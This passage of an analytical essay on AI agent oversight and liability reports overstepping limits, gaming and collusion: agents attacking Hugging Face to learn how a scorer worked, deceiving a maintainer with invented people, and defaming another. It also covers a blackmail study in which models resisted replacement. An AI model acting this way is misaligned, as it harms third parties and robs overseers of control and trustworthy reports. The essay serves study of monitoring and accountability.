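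These are one company's figures about its own models, and Anthropic notes that such things are hard for outsiders to observe. Among the outside work it cites, a survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people, and Sarkar found that experienced developers are more likely to accept code that an agent wrote. Neither finding, as Anthropic summarises it, shows whether the supervisors were paying attention. Software is also an unusually easy case because a programmer can run tests before releasing anything, whereas the manager has no test that would fail when the company loses a backup it will need next year.

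### A small risk over many steps

Suppose that on every step an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something outside its assignment. The rate is invented, but it would be a good one for a person. If each step is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such act in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

The table shows the results for a short run, a long run, and a long run that a person partly reviews, catching bad actions before they take effect.

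| Steps | Review | Chance that a bad act gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 4.9% |
| 2,000 | None | 86.5% |
| 2,000 | 90% of steps, catching every bad act | 18.1% |
| 2,000 | 90% of steps, catching half of the bad acts | 66.7% |

Even with the flawless reviewer in the third row, the risk is much larger than in the short run with no review. She would have to check 1,950 of the 2,000 steps to bring it down to the short run's 4.9%.

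The assumptions that steps are independent and equally risky don't hold in real runs. Reading an invoice is unlikely to go wrong, while the overnight system took the riskier step of turning to the backups only after the easy savings had run out. Mistakes can also share a cause. If the model misreads the assignment on the third turn, the misreading stays in the context and may affect everything that follows. But an agent sometimes notices and repairs its own mistake.

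Spot checks can be much more effective when mistakes share a common cause. If the average stays at one bad act per 1,000 steps, but all the bad acts occur in the one run in 20 where the model has misunderstood the job, then the model goes wrong on one step in 50 in those runs. The chance that a 2,000-step run contains a bad act falls to about 5%, but a run that goes wrong contains about 40 of them. A manager who reads a random tenth of the steps will find a bad act in 98% of the runs that contain any, and can then stop the run or inspect the rest. If mistakes were independent, reading and correcting a tenth of the steps would only reduce the risk that a run contains an uncorrected bad act from 86.5% to 83.5%.

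A user can also choose which actions to review by how hard they would be to reverse. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample of customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, a run of 2,000 steps would include 16 irreversible ones, and the manager could approve those and leave the rest unreviewed. But it is hard to identify them beforehand. Switching off the payroll server seems reversible because it can be switched back on, but if it is still off on payday, employees might not be paid on time.

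### The pressure to hand over more

Sixteen approvals a night take very little time, but a competitor may do without them. Gwern argued in 2016 that dropping human checks becomes more tempting as software gets faster. Once a model can do an hour's job in six minutes but the user still needs an hour to check it, the user looks like the only obstacle.

A firm can give in to this pressure even when it would prefer that every firm kept the check. Suppose two rival companies each spend $10,000 a month on people who review their agents' work, and the review saves each of them $15,000 a month in accidents. By itself, dropping the review would cost a company $5,000 a month. But if only one drops it, that company can lower its prices and take $20,000 a month in profit from its rival, which leaves it $15,000 ahead. The rival can cut its loss from $20,000 to $5,000 by dropping its own review and winning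 its customers back. So each company does better without the review whatever the other does, but if both drop it, both end up $5,000 a month worse off than when they started.

But neither company would gain by dropping the review if it saved each of them more than $30,000 a month in accident costs. Competition is most likely to remove people when a firm keeps the savings and someone else suffers the accidents. In the original example, a rule requiring both companies to keep the review would leave both better off, so people can act together to reduce this pressure.

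### Obedient agents and collective control

In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at the company, considers how the same pressure could affect a whole economy. The essay is adapted from his October 2026 Harvard lecture and gives his own views, not OpenAI's. He imagines a firm whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the manufacturing, all better than competitors whose staff use AI. If people only slow the firm down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. When enough firms do this, markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

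Users could lose the ability to correct their agents' work even if no agent disobeys. The manager's agent could ask a supplier's sales agent for a lower price, and the sales agent could offer one in return for a longer contract. Both would be within their assignments, and both users would be satisfied with the result. After some years of this, there might be nobody at either company who understood the contracts well enough to object to one. *A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay* describes an early step in this direction at the power company AES, where AI agents cut the time for an audit from fourteen days to one hour. The essay questions whether the person left supervising still exercises judgement or merely assents. Its general argument, that institutions have served human interests only because they needed human participation, comes from the paper "Gradual Disempowerment".

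Ball makes a similar argument about governments in *These Parchment Barriers*. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. A state with automated forces, an automated bureaucracy and revenue from data centres might not need their cooperation. A soldier's ability to refuse, which Fernández-Macías treats as the mark of agency, has also been a check on whoever gives the orders. An automated army that never refused an order would fit the instrument reading completely, but it would remove that check.

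Ball rejects what he sees as a "silent consensus" in the industry, where many people accept the end of human primacy because they consider it inevitable, whether or not they like it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), his main evidence is that people who held this view five or ten years ago would probably have expected much more unemployment from systems as capable as today's. This is evidence against a quick displacement of workers, but it is weaker evidence about control, because people can keep their jobs and still approve whatever an agent proposes. Ball also conceded that he might be wrong, and that many basic tenets of liberalism may have to be abandoned if autonomous companies begin to outcompete human ones.

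*AI as Normal Technology* gives a more thorough argument against inevitability. It predicts that the economic effects of AI will take decades, as those of electricity did, and describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies. It also predicts that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. The essay presents this future as a median outcome rather than a certainty. In that future, the companies in the example above would compete partly on how well they supervise AI, which is plausible wherever customers can tell the difference.

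Even those who want people to stay in charge of AI disagree about which people should be. In The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critic who shares Ball's goal objects that his remedies would restrict knowledge of AI to a trusted few, presumably including OpenAI, and so leave only a small part of humanity in control.

By November 2026, the heads of the leading laboratories were debating how much control people should hand to AI. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that relies partly on unnamed sources, describes a common view inside Anthropic that people should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that society will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Alexandr Wang, who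 leads AI at Meta, replied that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wants people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Amodei has often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Altman had also written in May that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. Building tools doesn't address Ball's worry, because every system in his story could be a tool. Training a model not to undermine oversight doesn't address it either if the overseers choose to leave.

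Supporters of a handover compare it to self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Such evidence is a good reason to let the cars drive, but not to give up the power to take them off the road. A city that wants to keep that power will still need to employ people who can tell when to use it.

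## Checking whether agents stay within their assignment

People would have to correct agents less often if agents kept to their assignments. Agents given incomplete instructions often overstep limits that nobody mentioned. It is more worrying if they also overstep limits that somebody stated, or that are too obvious to state. For example, the operations manager might write "work only in the test account", but she wouldn't think to add "don't invent a colleague to vouch for you", because no employee would need to be told that.

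Ethan Mollick reports in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that he asked two agents to help him with a task and one of them emailed his colleague. He blames himself, because he had earlier given that agent permission to send email. But an agent can have permission to send a message that its assignment doesn't call for, so a reviewer has to compare its actions with the assignment as well as with its permissions.

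It also helps to read the agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which many models work through a problem before acting. Clearer names can fix the problem if the manager's agent deletes a production database because it confused two names, but not if it writes that the production database is off limits and then deletes it. A chain of thought is an imperfect guide to what caused an action, but it can at least show that the limit was in the model's context.

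### Runs on the live internet

*Incident Report* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and counted 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations on the live internet, spread across 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

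Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Mythos 5 left its scope in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and Sol in 1 of its 35, or about 3%. One can't expect the same rates elsewhere, partly because the runs affected each other. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left online.

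The limits were clear on only some points. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the simulated networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. But the prompt didn't explain how agents could use the internet, which AISI had opened so that they could download software, and no one told them not to deceive strangers. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. Faulty prompts don't fully explain why agents went outside the scope, because they also did so in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

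AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the agents did not break out of the test environment. AISI also can't say when an agent thought the people it contacted were real and when it thought they were part of the exercise. This makes it harder to predict what the same model would do in an office, but the maintainer was a real person in either case.

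Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The comparison fits because a genie grants the wish by means the wisher would have forbidden. The genie serves someone else's goal, as the instrument reading requires, but the wisher has lost control of what happens.

### A newer model with two different results

AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, this time entirely in simulation and again with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. It looked for unrequested supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that the real target will later install. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

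However, OpenAI says that in its own tests Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to do things like make unauthorised transactions or get around controls in realistic office settings. Socket objects that the launch announcement left out outside evaluators' less favourable findings, though OpenAI's system card describes some of them.

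Both sets of results could be correct. An agent completes an attack only if it tries one and has the skill to finish it. Suppose, for illustration, that both models try in 30% of runs. If Sol succeeds in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, their completion rates will be about 6% and 29%, even though they are equally willing to leave their scope. The tests may also have differed in how much an agent stood to gain by leaving its scope. A reviewer should therefore ask how often a model *tried*, because a model that tries and fails may have a more skilful successor. Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, and OpenAI shelved its planned public release, according to Reuters.

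### The blackmail test and its critics

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether AI agents would resort to blackmail, which an assignment should not have to forbid. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. From the emails, the agent could learn that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not eliminate it.

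The researchers had written the story so that the agent had few options other than blackmail or failure. Archer and Suhendra deny that the blackmail is evidence of rogue AI. They think models extend plots, and blackmail is a fairly obvious continuation of a story with an affair, a deadline and an email account. This is a good reason not to use the 96% as a forecast for any real company. It is less reassuring about what an agent might do with a real mailbox, since some real mailboxes contain the same material.

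The DeepSeek result also shows that open-weight models can behave this way. Other tests of open-weight models have mostly found milder problems, such as DeepSeek-v4's tendency to act on vague instructions without asking. But those tests used routine office and software work, so they can't show how the same models would behave with a strong reason to overstep.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known case also began as a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, from a target program. Under the instructions, any other route counted as a failure. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

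OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an independent one in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, both of which study AI risk.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up when agents began to communicate. Agents that were stuck could have reported it, but they looked for another way to pass. About 1,200 of them found a shared channel, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face. (The 1,200 that Social Europe gives for the attack is the number that communicated.) They ran their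 own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cyber classifiers OpenAI had switched off for the test.

Within hours of opening the channel, the agents had a method for producing the correct flags without doing the tasks. They didn't rely on it because they believed a scorer would read their records and reject flags obtained the wrong way. Most joined the attack hoping to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

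The investigators' findings are hard to reconcile with Fortune's (2026) suggestion a month earlier, in late July, that the models may not have considered their work cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Of 533 agents that had been on the channel for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in.

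Wijk and colleagues found that ethical hesitation rarely limited what the agents did. A few agents did decline to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. The researchers searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which went through with it.

The investigators spent six days on site and had far more text than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was one of those involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The percentages are therefore rough. The quotations are better evidence that at least some agents had noticed the limit before they crossed it.

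### Obedience, or a loss of control

The essay in Social Europe describes the incident as obedience rather than rebellion, since the agents broke out to serve an assigned goal. Breakthrough Journal also sees little evidence that they acted of their own volition. Its essay notes that training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured environment. Archer and Suhendra blame the models' inability to question a plan.

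These explanations are plausible, but "obedience" describes only half of what happened. OpenAI told the agents to get the flag and to get it by a particular route. They pursued the flag and disregarded the route. If a company tells a salesman to win a contract without paying bribes and he wins it by paying them, nobody would call him obedient. Like the coding agent that rewrites a test to make it pass, the agents were pursuing a passing score, which is closer to what training had rewarded than to what OpenAI had asked for. People also designed those rewards, as a defender can point out, but that makes the agents obedient to their training, which doesn't help a user who wants them to obey her.

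Some agents also gave up on their assigned goals. Each had its own task, but several risked failing it to gather information for the others. Social Europe attributes this to developers having trained the models to coordinate, and says "sacrifice" is just the human-sounding language they use. That training may well explain the behavior, but the behavior still wasn't part of the assignment. Some of these agents thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have had little to lose. But OpenAI found others that had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting credentials and access because they might be useful to the group.

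Agents also took orders from each other. Of 100 sampled agents that joined during the busiest hour, 25 were acting at least partly on an assignment from another agent, and 97 showed interest in the scorer. One agent stopped because its instructions didn't cover an attack on Hugging Face. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the second agent had no formal authority over the first, but its choice took effect.

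Mollick concludes from the incident that an agent can take a goal, make a plan, adjust it, coordinate over time and involve real people without anyone asking it to, and that none of this shows that it is conscious. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot and says it may be the last one we get.

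The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Social Europe grants that the instruments were out of control, and neither Mollick nor OpenAI needs to claim that the agents had goals of their own. But they emphasize different problems, which call for different fixes. If the problem was misplaced obedience, the developer should fix the impossible tasks and stop rewarding cheating. If it was a loss of control, the developer needs better monitoring and stronger barriers even when the tasks are sound. OpenAI says it is doing both.

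It is harder to say what this means for an ordinary user, because the task came from a developer's own evaluation, and the agents that did most of the damage ran on a closed model that the developer never meant to release. Tens of thousands of agents ran at once, some for days. OpenAI later found that its production harness and system prompt can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this benchmark more than 100-fold. That is encouraging for customers of a hosted product, but published weights come without that harness, and OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

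### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Breakthrough Journal also claims that every high-profile incident has involved models whose limits were being tested. An episode from February 2026 is a counterexample. As Willison (2026) recounts, an account called crabby-rathbun, apparently an OpenClaw agent, offered a minor speed improvement to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts that volunteers maintain. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, turned it down because the job was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer. The account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

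In his own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), Shambaugh describes the agent's post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. He calls the episode the first case of its kind outside a laboratory.

Deciding whether the agent left its assignment requires knowing what the assignment was. At first nobody knew who ran the account, and the operator later came forward anonymously. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes a setup with models from several providers, scheduled runs and minimal supervision. Running an agent this way amounts to telling it to carry on without asking, but not to attack a critic. The operator's word is weak evidence about whether the agent was ever told to do that, because someone who had ordered or written the post would have good reason to blame the software.

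404 Media calls the agent "alleged" and gives another reason for caution: Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a lot of human activity posing as interesting AI behaviour. Willison, however, thought the agent was autonomous enough to have answered the rejection by itself. That seems more likely, given the operator's description, but it isn't certain.

OpenAI set the rule that its agents broke, but in this case matplotlib's volunteers had reserved the job for people, and the operator couldn't waive that rule. An assignment can't authorise an agent to ignore other people's rules about their own projects. As for the blog post, most employees would know without being told that they shouldn't publish an attack on someone who had turned down their work. A few human programmers have done so, though, and models learn from what people write.

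### Both cases under the three tests

| Test | Hugging Face break-in | Matplotlib episode |
|---|---|---|
| Were the goals the system's own? | Mostly not. The agents wanted to pass OpenAI's test, though some drifted into working for the group | Probably not. The post seems to have served the aim of getting code accepted |
| Who chose the steps? | The agents, including a target outside their stated scope | The agent, if the operator's account is true |
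| Could people follow and correct the work? | OpenAI could stop the runs but noticed too late | The operator could have, but hardly watched. Shambaugh could only reject the code |

The verdict on the agents' goals in the break-in would be different if they had kept attacking after learning that nobody would check their route. The wish to pass could then no longer explain the attack, and we would have to look for another aim that training had instilled. Outsiders can't run this experiment on the research model behind most of the activity because OpenAI has closed off access to it. In the matplotlib case, the verdict would be different if the agent had kept attacking Shambaugh after its operator told it to stop.

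Who chose the steps depends on the instructions. If an OpenAI engineer had told the agents to find the scorer by any means, the engineer would have made much of the choice. If the operator wrote the blog post, or told the agent to retaliate against anyone who rejected its code, the agent had no more control than a word processor does. A general instruction to stand up for itself would fall in between, because the agent would still have chosen the victim and the method.

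The verdict on correction in the break-in is the one that could most easily have been different. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw early signs that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't understand what these signs meant. Their repairs accidentally deleted the agents' earlier messages, and within days the agents had set up a new channel. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, but OpenAI didn't begin stopping the runs until July 19. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If someone had acted on that alert, people would have kept control, even though the agents' goals and first steps would have been the same. In the matplotlib case, a harness that held every public post for the operator's approval would have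 been enough, provided the operator read the posts.

### How many clean runs are enough

A reviewer can recreate the same situation on a small scale. In a copy of the company's cloud account, she asks the agent to cut the bill by a fifth and forbids it to touch the backups, but sets up the account so that only a tenth can be saved without deleting them. She leaves the agent able to delete them. The agent passes if it saves the tenth and reports that it can't save more within the rule. She should also record deletion attempts that the harness blocks and runs in which the agent writes down the rule before breaking it.

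One clean run is weak evidence that an agent stays within its assignment. If an agent leaves its scope in one of every 35 runs on average, the rate Sol showed in AISI's test, there is still a 56% chance, or (34/35)^20, that 20 independent runs will all be clean. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 independent runs without a violation. Even that may not be enough for a popular product, because a 1% rate would mean about 100 violations a day if users started 10,000 such jobs daily.

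Given OpenAI's factor of 100, 299 clean runs with every safeguard on would probably be a poor guide to how the same model behaves without them. If the developer may publish the weights, she has to repeat the series with the safeguards removed, in an environment closed off from real people and live systems.

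## Settling who answers for what an agent did

Even a long series of clean tests leaves some chance that an agent will harm someone after release, and that person may never have agreed to deal with an agent. Suppose the operations manager's company stores family photographs for paying customers. One night its agent, still trying to cut the cloud bill, deletes the only copies of 400 customers' photographs. The customers will want to know who answers for this. Calling the agent a tool seems to settle the question, since people don't sue tools.

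Social Europe gives responsibility as a further reason to see AI agents as instruments. It argues that responsibility for what an AI system does lies with whoever set its goals and operating parameters. If people credited the system with real agency, they could start to hold it responsible instead of its makers and operators, giving them an excuse. Kahl has a similar worry. He accepts "agentic" as an engineer's word for software that carries out tasks by itself, but thinks the main danger is attributing agency to systems that do not author their own standards and bear no responsibility.

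The appeal to accountability fails as an argument about what agents *are*, because a belief can give people an excuse and still be true. Airlines would find it easier to discipline pilots if engines never failed on their own, but engines sometimes do.

The argument could still show that it is *useful* to call agents tools, but only if people would stop being responsible once a machine counted as an agent, and the right people would stay responsible as long as it counted as a tool. The second condition is somewhat doubtful, because "whoever set the goals and the parameters" could mean the user, the deployer or the developer. *Behind the Paper*, a philosopher's note on delegation to AI, observes that human accountability can erode while all the humans are still present, because their roles have become blurred.

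### Blame when nobody could foresee the outcome

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally blame a machine's maker or operator only if that person could have foreseen and controlled what it did. But a learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has learned since it left its maker, so the maker can't predict it and the operator can't fully control it. It would therefore be unfair to blame either of them, and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

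This argument applies even if the machine is a tool, because it depends only on the machine being too unpredictable for anyone to have foreseen what it did. Calling an agent a tool therefore does not close the responsibility gap.

One reply is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. The IT department could have known that a system with permission to delete files would sooner or later delete the wrong ones, even though it couldn't have known which photographs would disappear. Negligence law generally requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition also requires that somebody understood the risk beforehand.

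Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), replied that people decide through their contracts, professional rules and laws who will answer for a machine, so a gap opens only where they neglect to decide. Sven Nyholm (2018) went further towards the control-shift reading. He allowed that a self-driving car or a military robot may have a limited kind of agency, but argued that it acts under people who supervise it and can stop it, so they remain responsible, much as they would for a subordinate. If he is right, counting a machine as an agent does not excuse its makers.

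These replies rebut the general claim that there is nobody to blame. They work less well when several careful people each knew only part of what was happening, as the manager, the IT department and the developer did. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) also showed that "responsibility" covers several things that can be missing separately, including blame for the harm and the ability to explain to the public what happened. An insurer could pay all 400 customers even if nobody could tell them why the agent did it. The law handles compensation best, because a court can order it without finding anyone morally to blame.

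### Software in the law of agency

Lawyers use "agent" in a third sense, distinct from those in computing and philosophy. Under the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a *principal* must agree that an *agent* will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent must consent to do so. The Restatement summarizes American case law, and courts often follow it, though it doesn't bind them.

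A computer program can't be an agent under agency law. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that the principal and the agent must each be a person, which includes corporations, because only a person can hold rights and owe duties. A program is an *instrumentality* of its user, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions in a way neither its designer nor its user expected, the user's position under agency law is the same as with any other faulty machine.

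This supports the instrument reading less than it might seem to. The Restatement excludes programs because they lack legal personality, and a program with its own goals would still lack it. DeMott notes that maritime law sometimes lets people sue a ship, though agency law also treats a ship as an instrumentality. Courts and legislatures give things a legal status to solve practical problems, so we can infer little about a thing from its status.

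The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, deals with contracts. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to start an action or respond to records "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew of the terms. So if the manager's agent signs a three-year commitment with a cloud provider, the company could well have to honour it. The official commentary calls these programs tools of whoever uses them. But its drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that act autonomously and not just automatically, and they invited courts to interpret the definition with that in mind.

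Treating the program as an instrument also leaves out the loyalty that a human agent owes the principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that computer science has paid much more attention to making agents follow instructions than to loyalty or to the outsiders that agents deal with. If the manager's agent favours a cloud company that pays the agent's developer, she can't sue the agent for disloyalty and has to find a duty that the developer owed her.

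### Each label as a company's excuse

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada tried the excuse that Social Europe warns about. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page of the website said the discount wasn't available after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

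The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a chatbot that gives wrong information is a simpler case than an agent that deletes things. But rejecting the excuse didn't require a special law about AI.

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the tool label helped the maker. Perplexity sells Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told the company to keep the assistant out of its store, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. A district court barred the assistant from the store in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on August 4.

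Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the appeals court's reasoning depended on how the product works. The browser runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for a product, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon with the assistant's help. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds the textual argument that the statute punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, which means a person. The court considered the assistant a tool, "however advanced" it was.

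By the court's account, Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating the store, yet the entry was legally the user's. Calling the assistant a tool kept a human, the customer, responsible for the access. This is awkward for the accountability argument, which was supposed to keep makers from escaping responsibility. But the court was also protecting customers, since it feared that Amazon's interpretation could expose them to criminal charges for helping Perplexity break in.

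The ruling is narrow. The court wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it did not decide claims in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). It also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. But IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that those terms address customers who deploy an agent, so the customers may be the ones breaking them. When Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant in September, it reminded shoppers in a popup that they had agreed to its conditions (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

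On September 10 the appeals court left its ruling in place despite a further challenge from Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading that court. Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that by December 1 a district judge had cut some of the new claims but allowed those about iPhones and iPads to proceed.

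Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, objects that where the browser runs is a poor test. Many agents now run on a virtual computer at the provider, so moving the same task from the user's laptop to a data centre could change who the law treats as having entered the store. Wu would ask whose task the agent was doing. A provider would normally inherit the user's permission, but would lose it if the platform could show that a particular visit served the provider's own projects.

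That is close to the instrument reading's test of whose purpose the work serves, and it seems a better rule for shopping than the court's. It wouldn't help the 400 customers, though, because the agent that deleted their photographs was working on the manager's task all night.

### Liability without the tool label

Courts have long dealt with harm caused by things that choose their own steps. In California, a dog's owner is liable for a bite in a public place even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. It doesn't matter that the dog was pursuing its own aims and not the owner's. Employers are liable for harm that employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer hired and trained them well. This is so even though employees have goals, can refuse orders and may know the job far better than the employer. So people don't stop being responsible because the thing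 that acted is an agent.

Since *Joel v. Morison*, an English case of 1834, courts have excused employers from liability when a servant was off on "a frolic of his own". DeMott denies that this excuse covers a malfunctioning program, so on this point the company is held to a stricter rule if its agent is a tool than if it is an employee. The company couldn't use the excuse when its agent went into the photographs.

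In other cases, treating the agent as a tool can reduce the company's liability. If a technician carelessly deletes the photographs, the company is liable even if it wasn't careless itself. But a tool can't be careless, so if software deletes them, the customers ordinarily have to show that some person was careless or that the product was defective. If the IT department had chosen a well-reviewed agent and set sensible limits, the customers might lose a negligence claim that they would have won if a technician had made the same mistake.

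Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a simple guardrail that will last as the technology changes. The law applies whether the AI is a tool or an agent, which suggests that legislators can get the practical benefit of the accountability argument without deciding which it is.

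California's AB 316 stops a company from pleading that "the AI did it", but it doesn't make anyone automatically liable. A victim still has to rely on some other rule, such as the general duty of ordinary care, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee lists as existing law. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so a company can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which was Matthias's point.

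Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. Present AI systems don't have intentions as people do, so a company could escape such rules by having software do what an employee used to do. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose holding the people and companies that use these systems to *objective standards*, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would have done, or treat someone as having intended the foreseeable results of an act. The aim is that nobody should owe less care to others because they replaced a human with a program.

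For the deleted photographs, a court could begin by asking what a competent technician would have done. If a competent technician would have checked for other copies before deleting, the deletion fell below the standard and the company is responsible for it. The court would not need to determine the model's intent. For the blog post attacking the Matplotlib maintainer, the court would similarly ask whether a reasonable person would have published those accusations without checking them.

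The comparison with people gets harder when an agent does something no technician could, such as review a million files in an hour. A court might then have to ask what a carefully built agent would have done, and experts will disagree about that for years. The standard also establishes only that the conduct was bad, so someone still has to divide the damages among the developer, the deployer and the user.

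### What a developer owes after publishing weights

With a hosted agent, the developer can be found, usually has some money, and often has a log of the run. A downloaded model may pass between several people before it does any harm. The deployer is usually the easiest party to find if it is a business, and the hardest if it is somebody like the anonymous operator in the Matplotlib case. Whoever retrained the model may be known only by a username, and although AB 316 names those who "modified" an AI system, it doesn't help a victim find them.

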